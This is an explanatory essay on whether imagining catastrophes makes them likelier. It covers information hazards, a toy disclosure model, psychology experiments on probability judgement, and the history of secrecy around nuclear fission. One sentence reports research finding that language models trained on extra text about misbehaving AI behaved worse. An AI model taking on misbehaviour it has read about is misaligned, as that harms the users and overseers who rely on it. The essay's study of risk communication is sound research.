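# Does imagining new catastrophes make them more likely, and how should safety planning treat speculative disaster scenarios?

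## How naming a danger can raise or lower its chance

Governments, scientists and security researchers regularly describe disasters that have not happened, such as a new kind of attack, an accident with a new technology, or a machine that its operators can no longer control. Each description lays out a pathway, a chain of events that could lead to a catastrophe. It is a speculative scenario if present evidence neither confirms the pathway nor rules it out. People write these scenarios to help prevent the disaster, but someone who wants to cause it can read them too. People in biology, computer security, counterterrorism and AI have argued over whether searching for new dangers makes the world safer.

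Imagining a catastrophe can raise its judged probability, which is how likely someone thinks it is, without changing its actual chance, which is how likely it is given what people will do. For example, someone who pictures a flood may then think floods are more likely, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments. Picturing the flood affects its actual chance only if someone acts on what they imagined.

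A forecast can change the thing it forecasts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, illustrated it with a bank run in which depositors wrongly believe that the bank is failing, take out their money, and so make it fail. In the stock example of the opposite effect, an economist predicts a wheat glut and a fall in price, farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never comes. According to Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, the essential step in such cases is that people come to believe a prediction and change their behaviour to get what they want. Forecasts of catastrophe often resemble the wheat forecast. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that policymakers who react to climate scientists' forecasts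 can change the probability of the predicted events.

For catastrophes, though, it seems too narrow to consider only the effects of people believing a prediction. A would-be attacker who reads that some kind of attack is likely doesn't have to agree, because learning that it is possible is enough. Harel describes a roughly similar case but sets it aside. In that case, newspaper editors with no opinion on a scientist's forecast report it anyway, and because the forecast was about the number of newspaper reports on science, they make it come true. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, gives a definition that fits better. It requires only that spreading the prediction changes the probability of the event from what it would have been had nobody spread it.

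### Kinds of information hazard

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could do harm or enable someone to do harm. The harm can be trivial, as when someone tells a friend how a film ends.

An idea hazard is an information hazard in which the general idea, without details, is enough to raise the risk. For example, if a café owner tells a competitor that she is thinking of delivering breakfasts, the competitor could copy the plan without her recipes or suppliers' prices, because he already knows how to make breakfast. Bostrom contrasts this with a data hazard, where the danger lies in the specifics, such as a blueprint.

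An attention hazard arises when pointing out something already known raises the risk of harm. For example, a notice asking office staff to leave the biscuits in the top cupboard alone draws attention to the biscuits. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and a public list of the most worrying ones shortens that search. The better defenders are at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. The fact that information is already on the internet is therefore a weaker defence of publishing it than it sounds.

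Speculative scenarios fit the definition of an information hazard a little awkwardly, because it covers only true information and nobody yet knows whether the scenarios are true. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on existential risk, deals with this sensibly in its explanation of Bostrom's terms. It says a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, because a hazard is a risk and the risk existed. Where nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers "potential information hazard", so that the label doesn't extend to all of biology. It also corrects the common mistake of reserving the term for knowledge that hurts whoever holds it, such as a film's ending. The term also covers knowledge such as attack plans, which mostly hurt other people.

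### How a description changes what people do

A warning can backfire most directly by giving an attacker the idea. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give a historical example in which nobody published a method. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War. Motives are hard to establish so long afterward, but if the account is right, the renunciation was enough to draw Japan's interest to the weapons.

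Warnings also attract readers who mean no harm. An engineer who learns that a technology could be dangerously powerful may be drawn to that power and want to build it first. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that even a publication without code or practical tools often prompts further work that makes the research easier to apply. Lewis and colleagues worry that public controversy over dangerous results also draws people in, by rewarding those who want notoriety or citations.

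Keeping an idea secret can also be dangerous. An enemy who finds out that somebody is hiding it may conclude that it is worth having and put more work into it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Writing about AI dangers also carries a newer risk that doesn't depend on human readers, because language models learn from text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that extra training documents about misbehaving AI made models misbehave more.

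Publicising a danger can also prompt people to build defences against it. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010), a study of when governments should share information that terrorists could use, describes two such cases. In the first, American power companies had not kept spares for certain custom-made components because these rarely fail in normal use. This left isolated substations exposed, since replacing a large transformer after an attack can take several months. The industry and the Department of Homeland Security began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had been published about this long-standing weakness. In the second, two academics, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used performance data from a government website to find a flaw in the fingerprint checks at American borders. They also found a remedy that would work even against people who knew how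 the system operated, and the programme set about adopting a version of it.

A warning can also stop people from causing a disaster by mistake. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some experts thought the paper should not have been published. The Australian government judged publication safer. Lewis and colleagues attribute much of that judgement to the worry that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without considering what it might produce.

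Nobody has shown which of these effects is larger overall. Bostrom acknowledges that studying some risk areas may do more harm than good, and says only that "one likes to believe" that such study reduces risk on balance.

### Silence, publication and private sharing

Some simple arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement turns on. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

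A researcher has found a pathway to an attack. Let *a* be the chance of a successful attack once attackers know the pathway and no new defence exists. Let *r*, for independent discovery, be the chance that attackers find the pathway without being told, within a stated period such as five years. Let *d*, the protective effect, be the fraction by which defences prompted by disclosure cut the chance of success. If the researcher tells only the defenders, they will do something, but less than they would after publication; call that smaller effect *d'*. Three options then leave three levels of risk:

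- Silence leaves *r* × *a*. Attackers have to find the pathway themselves, but if they do, no new defence stands in their way.
- Publication leaves *a* × (1 − *d*). Attackers know the pathway for certain, and they face the full new defence.
- Private sharing leaves *r* × *a* × (1 − *d'*). Attackers have to find the pathway and then face the weaker defence.

The argument that naming a danger can raise its chance is familiar in computer security. Rescorla (2004, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*) wrote in a mailing-list exchange that a flaw a well-meaning researcher finds and keeps quiet about leads to no break-ins unless attackers also find it or another researcher discloses it.

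Publication is better than silence when 1 − *d* is less than *r*, or equivalently when *d* is greater than 1 − *r*. Here 1 − *r* is the chance that attackers would have stayed ignorant. Publication removes that chance, so the new defences must be worth more than that chance was. Because *a* cancels out, a deadlier attack raises the stakes without changing which option is better.

Take *d* = 0.3 and *d'* = 0.2:

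| Independent discovery (*r*) | Silence | Publication | Private sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9*a* | 0.7*a* | 0.72*a* |
| 0.8 | 0.8*a* | 0.7*a* | 0.64*a* |
| 0.1 | 0.1*a* | 0.7*a* | 0.08*a* |

Publication carries the lowest risk, by a narrow margin, when attackers will almost certainly find the pathway anyway, but it multiplies the risk by seven when they probably won't. People who argue about "openness versus secrecy" tend to miss the middle row, where publication is safer than silence but riskier than telling the defenders privately. With these numbers, publication is the best of the three options only when *r* is above 0.875, which is (1 − *d*) divided by (1 − *d'*).

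The effect of naming a danger therefore depends heavily on *r*, and people guess at it with great confidence. A state homeland security official told Shapiro and Siegel about colleagues who are sure that "we will give terrorists ideas", which assumes that terrorists would not think of them on their own. Researchers have estimated *r* for software flaws, but nobody has an estimate for most catastrophes.

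The protective effect varies just as much, and Shevlane and Dafoe explain why. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically, so *d* is high. This helps explain why *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) confidently urges companies to publish their analyses of how someone might attack their products. It concedes that revealing an unrepaired weakness is dangerous, but argues that the company ought to repair it anyway. Physical locks are harder to fix. When a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings in 2003, the only complete cure was to give up master keys. With nuclear weapons, publication helps defenders even less, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to these harder cases, because its misuse exploits ordinary social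 habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

If private sharing protected as well as publication, it would always be the better choice in this model. The case for publication therefore depends on the gap between *d* and *d'*, and Shapiro and Siegel give reasons to expect a large one. Officials who share selectively must know which experts to ask and what those experts need. The managers of the border fingerprint programme had never considered that anyone could game it in the way Wein and Baveja described, so they had no reason to consult either researcher. Owners may also decline to pay for protection that mostly benefits others, and publication puts pressure on them that a confidential briefing does not. For example, when the American nuclear regulator revised the list of threats that power-plant guards must be able to defeat, it left out certain weapons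 that intelligence analysts took seriously, because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against.

Private sharing also carries a risk of leaks, which the formula leaves out. Telling a few people is riskiest when *r* is low, which is also when secrecy matters most. If *r* is 0.1, private sharing loses its whole advantage over silence once there is a chance of just under 3 per cent that the briefing reaches attackers who would otherwise have stayed ignorant. At *r* = 0.9, private sharing beats silence even if a leak is certain, because attackers were unlikely to stay ignorant anyway.

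Many proposals combine these options. Under tiered disclosure, everyone gets the general finding and only vetted people get the details. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured something close to this for models of AI risk. Tiered disclosure suits data hazards but does nothing against an idea hazard, because the general finding is the dangerous part. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee that withholds a finding should record who could misuse it, how plausible and how large the harm is, what milder measures could work, and when to review the decision. The review matters because *r* tends to rise as techniques get cheaper and more people learn them.

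### What the model leaves out

In the model, every attacker reads and can use what researchers publish, which is plainly too pessimistic. Attackers have to notice the work, understand it and have the money and skill to apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to use a published finding but not capable enough to have made it. Publication changes little for attackers outside that zone. Even so, when *r* is low, publication is worse than silence unless it informs very few attackers. With *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3, it has to inform fewer than about one in twenty of those who would otherwise have stayed ignorant.

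Using a single *r* also groups very different people together. Lewis and colleagues reason that defenders can share an easily discovered danger widely if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, since they probably know it already. But publicising even an easy discovery is risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, because plenty of them would never have made it. Attackers can also switch targets. Shapiro and Siegel show that better protection at one site may push an attack to another that the government values more, in which case *d* overstates the gain.

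People also disagree about what belongs in *r*. Researchers sometimes justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of *r*, because if everyone reasoned that way, everyone would publish. They suggest that a researcher instead ask which decision would be best for the whole field to adopt.

The model's largest omission is accidents. It includes attackers and defenders, but nobody who causes a catastrophe by mistake while trying to do something useful. Such people are dangerous because they don't know about the risk, so a warning that reaches them can only help, provided they heed it. If *b* is the chance of an accident without a public warning, and *s* is the fraction of that chance which a warning removes, then publication lowers the risk of an accident by *b* × *s*. At *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3, it also adds 0.6*a*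 to the risk of attack, so it is worth doing if *b* × *s* is greater than 0.6*a*. When a pathway appeals to no attacker but ordinary researchers could follow it by accident, *a* is tiny and the case for publishing is strong even though *r* is low. The size of *s* depends on how the people building the technology respond. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some will be negligent or will put other goals ahead of the risk. They also mention that researchers can hold back a faulty technology until they have fixed it, a remedy that is not available against attackers.

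## Experiments on imagining an event and judging its probability

A warning leads to a defence only if someone takes it seriously, which depends partly on how likely they think the danger is. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, usually by asking students about harmless topics such as elections and cars that won't start. The experiments measure only judged probability, but officials use the same kind of judgement to decide which catastrophes to prepare for.

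### Picturing an outcome

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning it. Students who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who had imagined a Ford victory. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained a hypothetical event, and attributed it to the causes people thought up while explaining. Carroll suspected instead that picturing an event makes it come to mind more easily, and that people treat this ease as a sign that the event is likely, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Students who also explained the imagined result judged its likelihood no differently from those who only pictured it, which favours Carroll's view.

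Carroll's other experiment had more mixed results. In it, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record, perhaps because a record is harder to picture than an invitation.

If people judge an event's probability by how easily they can imagine it, then struggling to imagine it should make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) tested this by asking people to imagine catching an illness. Some were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and headaches, and others were given hard ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made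 people think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely. Asking officials to imagine a strange catastrophe could therefore reassure them, because it is hard to picture.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) uses availability to argue that merely discussing an unlikely hazard may raise its perceived risk, whatever the evidence indicates. Its example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers publicly raised the remote possibility of contamination by newly created organisms, and quickly regretted it. People praised them at first, but the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and the scientists who had spoken up eventually came to be seen as villains. The story is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of imagining,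 because people may also reasonably worry more when they learn that experts are worried.

A higher judged probability can also be more accurate. *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, a research summary from the MCAB Lab, covers studies published in 2021. In one, pairing facts about the pandemic with imagined consequences improved people's perception of the risk. In another, imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission selectively for older adults.

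### Why a detailed story seems likelier

People who write scenarios add details to make them convincing, but adding a detail can't raise the probability of the whole story. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that two countries will break off relations next year, and that an invasion would come first in a quarter of those cases. The chance of an invasion followed by a break is then 0.25 per cent. In general, the probability of A and B together is the probability of B multiplied by the probability of A given B. Since the latter can't exceed 1, the product can't exceed the probability of B alone.

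Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that professionals commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

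Tversky and Kahneman got a similar result with 245 students in Canada. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2 per cent. The rest estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1 per cent.

Their explanation is that people slip into answering an easier, more natural question. They judge how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, instead of how likely both events are together. The answer to the easier question is high, which raises their estimate. An experiment with a health survey supports this. In it, 58 per cent of students thought a man picked at random from the survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share making this error fell to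 29 per cent when the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, which removed the causal link.

Some critics reply that people make no mistake, because they take "probable" to mean "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman could answer this because they also ran a version with bets. Students could bet on a sequence of five rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, or on the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, so the shorter one is always the better bet. But the longer one has a larger share of greens, which makes it seem more typical of the die, and 65 per cent of the students playing for real money chose it.

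A different objection seems stronger for the Poland problem. Each forecaster saw only one version, and someone who hadn't thought of an invasion could learn from the longer version that it was a believable route to a break in relations, and sensibly raise their estimate of a break by any route. On this reading, the 0.14 per cent estimate was too low because the forecasters had overlooked a pathway. The objection doesn't explain the bets or the health survey, where people compared both options directly. But it means that a gap between two groups' estimates can come from overrating a story or from underrating the outcome it leads to.

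### What people miss when a list is incomplete

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that imagining scenarios leads people to overrate outcomes that require a series of likely steps and underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A plan that needs seven independent steps to work, each with a 90 per cent chance, succeeds only 48 per cent of the time, even though no particular failure looks likely. Engineers try to track such failures with a fault tree, a branching chart of the things that could go wrong.

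Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a chart is incomplete. The chart showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, and a last category for all other problems. One group of students saw the full chart, while two others saw charts missing three of the six main branches. Each student divided 100 starting failures among the categories on their chart. The researchers told them that the main categories probably didn't cover everything.

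If people had allowed for the missing branches, "all other problems" would have absorbed their share. The results, as Slovic and colleagues report them, fell far short of that:

| Who saw the shortened chart | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
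| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The "should" column comes from people who saw the full chart, so it measures consistency, not accuracy about real cars. The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which is slightly harsh, since the mechanics gave the missing branches about half of what they should have and the students in the top row gave under a third. But the groups were small, and half is still a large miss for professional mechanics.

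Students assigned most of the missing share to the remaining branches. Those who saw the full chart blamed the battery for 26 per cent of failures, while those in the top row blamed it for 43 per cent. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened chart also judged starting failures overall to be less likely. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole danger look smaller and the listed parts look too important.

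The students had some reason to trust the chart, because whoever draws one usually includes the main faults. Planners can take less reassurance from this, because they often draw their own charts. The experimenters also knew what they had removed, whereas nobody has a full chart of the ways a new technology could cause a catastrophe.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for much of this in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities. A description's support is how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A against B is A's support divided by the total support for A and B. Spelling out what a general description includes, which they call unpacking, usually increases its support.

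Suppose engineers know that a town's power cut was caused by a storm, a worn-out part or a human mistake. Let each cause have a support of 2 when named. Someone judging the storm compares it with "something else", a vague phrase that brings to mind only some of what it covers, so it gets a support of, say, 3 instead of 4. The judged probability of a storm is then 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40 per cent. If other people judge the worn-out part and the mistake in the same way, the three answers add up to 120 per cent. Someone who compares all three named causes side by side gives each a third.

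Doctors' probability estimates for a patient can also add up to more than 100 per cent when each doctor judges only one outcome. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four mutually exclusive outcomes. The average estimates were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for dying within a year of leaving, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living longer, a total of 164 per cent. When one group of medical students estimated the probability of surviving the hospital stay and another the probability of not surviving it, the two averages added up to 99 per cent, as support theory predicts.

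Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that the results can be fully explained by the physicians taking the question as a hint that their outcome was likely, because the physicians had been told that other physicians were judging different outcomes.

Unpacking can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students and said that many diagnoses were possible. When they mentioned only sinusitis as an example, 20 per cent of the students recommended a CT scan of her head. When they also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32 per cent did.

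Support theory doesn't always hold. In a conference paper, Edward Wisniewski and colleagues found that people judged a category less probable when its description named unusual examples. They suggest that people understand a general description in terms of its typical cases, so an unusual example makes them think of something that seems unlikely. This resembles the result with the hard-to-imagine disease. A planner who illustrates a broad danger with the most outlandish ways it could happen may persuade people that the danger as a whole is unlikely.

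### Experts who imagine too many futures

Political psychologists often argue that national security officials are too certain of their judgements, as Friedman (2025) recounts in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Consultants sell scenario exercises as a way to correct this overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political forecasts, tried such exercises on some of his experts, asking them to imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy.

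The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that then didn't happen. "Foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts, were the worst affected when working on their own specialism. Foxes generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory, but here hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities.

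The 158 per cent is an error whether or not Canada breaks up. The failed predictions are weaker evidence, because Canada would probably have stayed together even if the chance of a break-up had been 10 per cent. Scoffing also has a drawback, because people who dismiss near misses are less able to learn from them. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to dismiss claims that history had nearly gone another way.

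### Correcting the estimates

A planner has to lower the probability that a single vivid story seems to have and raise the small probability that people leave for pathways missing from a list. Making one correction doesn't fix the other error. In the car experiment, people made both mistakes at once, assigning too much probability to the battery and too little to all the causes the chart left out.

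Imagining several different outcomes is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. It helped in another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, in which 59 hospital doctors at Stanford judged what was wrong with a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above" put the probability of gastroenteritis at 31 per cent, while those who saw three more diagnoses put it at 16 per cent. But imagining more outcomes made Tetlock's experts worse at judging probabilities. A likely reason for the difference is that the doctors knew their numbers had to add up to 100 per cent, while nothing in Caplan's account suggests that the experts had to correct theirs.

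Requiring the numbers to add up to 100 therefore looks useful, provided the list includes the possibility that no catastrophe happens. But this rule can't identify pathways that nobody has listed. The people in the car experiment also had to make their numbers add up to 100, and they still gave too little to the missing branches.

It also helps to show people that one event contains another. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students the arguments for each dice sequence, 76 per cent picked the correct one. A similar argument was much less effective in a problem about a woman's job and politics, so its effect may depend on how obviously the question is about chance. Asking about frequencies, such as how many of 1,000 similar projects would fail, can also help. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts of an event exceed their estimate for the whole by less when they judge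 frequencies than when they judge probabilities.

The best test of training comes from a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures, but also to avoid giving them probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Each course took about 45 minutes.

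Both courses improved accuracy, probability training more so. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. Among people working alone, the average score for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. These gains are small but impressive for 45 minutes' work. They suggest that imagining more futures need not do the damage it did in Tetlock's exercise if people also learn to check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

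Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose using scenarios to identify plausible futures and then estimating how likely each one is. An organisation could also assign these tasks to different people, so that nobody estimates the probability of a scenario they wrote.

Tournament questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, but a catastrophe may be decades away or never come, so forecasts of one are hard to check. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and in which countries were nuclear powers. The last of these could not be scored until 2022. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. If that pattern holds for other subjects,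 a planner could use experts' short-range records to judge how far to trust their long-range estimates.

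## Nuclear fission: secrecy that told a rival what to look for

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later, American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The novelist H. G. Wells had described such weapons in 1914, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had read the novel, later tried to stop his colleagues from publishing work that could lead to atomic bombs. Some published anyway and others eventually withheld their results, so the case gives some evidence about both publication and secrecy.

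### What Szilard took from Wells

In *The World Set Free*, Wells imagined a world war in 1956 in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities. He drew the science from existing work, and his dedication acknowledges that long passages came from a chapter of a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy.

Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that the novel made a great impression on him in 1932, but he took it as fiction and didn't wonder whether such things could happen. The vivid scenario seems to have barely changed how likely he thought they were. In September 1933, in London after leaving Nazi Germany, he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's remark, which set him thinking. While crossing a street, he realised that if an element released two neutrons (uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus) each time it absorbed one, a large enough amount of it could sustain a chain reaction.

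Szilard told this story decades later, but a letter from the time supports part of it. On 17 March 1934, he sent Wells's book to Sir Hugo Hirst, who ran the General Electric Company, with a note recommending a few pages (correspondence with the General Electric Company, 1934). Szilard joked that it was all moonshine, then added that the writers' forecast about industrial uses might prove more accurate than the scientists'. He had filed the first of his patent applications in nuclear physics five days earlier. He was clearly thinking about Wells while he worked on the idea, though the letter can't show that he got it from Wells.

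Compared with this evidence, some later accounts overstate the novel's influence on Szilard and others understate it. The Nuclear Museum says the novel triggered his "fascination with atomic energy", while the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports that he did not credit it as an inspiration. Szilard's own account falls in between. He said that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells, and that this was why he wanted to keep his patent secret. As far as the documents show, the novel influenced the precautions he took more than it influenced his physics.

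### A secret patent

A patent normally makes an invention public. British law allowed an exception if the inventor assigned the patent to the government, so Szilard gave his patent on the chain reaction to the Admiralty, which sealed it in 1936. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggests that Szilard also hoped officials would pay for the research, but they weren't interested. Szilard didn't know which element would work and had no experiments to support him, and Wellerstein thinks people at the time could reasonably have seen him as a bit of a crank.

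In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he had in mind.

By December 1938 Szilard had given up, and he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Germany had found that neutrons could split uranium, a process called fission, and he cancelled the request. Keeping the patent secret had probably protected very little, since the chemists had found the missing piece without needing to see it.

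### The appeal of 1939

Whether fission could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons it released. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on the question secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, he called a chain reaction a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

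On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He warned that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about uranium, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and had asked their journal to hold back the papers.

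The cable, signed by Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, finally went out on 31 March. It proposed that scientists still send papers to journals, to get credit for being first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting both that a bomb was feasible and that secrecy would work. Joliot replied that he favored publishing at once.

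Weart gives several reasons for Joliot's decision. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and thought a bomb was many years away. He doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money for work on nuclear power. He also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

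People on both sides of the Atlantic also thought, wrongly, that the secret was already out. The French had probably read an American news release that gave the impression that a group in Washington had beaten them to their discovery. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the unpublished results and sworn him to secrecy. When Rabi, at Columbia, found that Goldhaber knew of them, he took this as proof that they had spread. Partly because of this mistake, George Pegram, the head of the Columbia department, decided that the group should publish.

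Both errors made independent discovery (*r*) look more likely than it was, as did Fermi and Joliot's belief that laboratories everywhere were racing to do the same experiment. Weart finds that only Paris and Columbia were doing it. That may be a slight undercount, because *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a Polish physicist, Joseph Rotblat, who noticed the same effect in 1939 and at first resolved to tell nobody. With at least three discoveries in one year, *r* was probably high over several years. It was much lower over a few months, and a few months could matter with a war coming.

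On 22 April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons. It was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and Weart credits the paper with prompting official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He concludes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". With hindsight that seems too strong. Germany never built a bomb, and according to Wellerstein the British convinced American science administrators in 1941 that one was practical. If the main goal was for the Allies to build a bomb before Hitler did, publication may even have helped.

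### The American silence and the graphite measurement

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard pressed the US government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

They did so mainly through Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had joined a committee of the National Research Council. On his own initiative, Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all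 American fission research.

Committee review came slightly too late for one paper. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a report by two Berkeley physicists on a first step towards making plutonium, which later fuelled the Nagasaki bomb. They hadn't seen the connection with fission. Asking individual researchers to hold back dangerous results doesn't help when they don't recognise the danger, which is a good argument for having a committee read the papers.

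The best argument for the silence is the graphite result. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but he kept it secret when Pegram asked him to. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

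Historians dispute this. Mark Walker, who wrote a history of the German project, argues that German army officials learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and chose heavy water because graphite that was pure enough looked too expensive. If so, they would have learned little from Fermi's figure. It might still have made the expense look more worthwhile, but that is a much weaker claim than that secrecy led the Germans to make the wrong choice.

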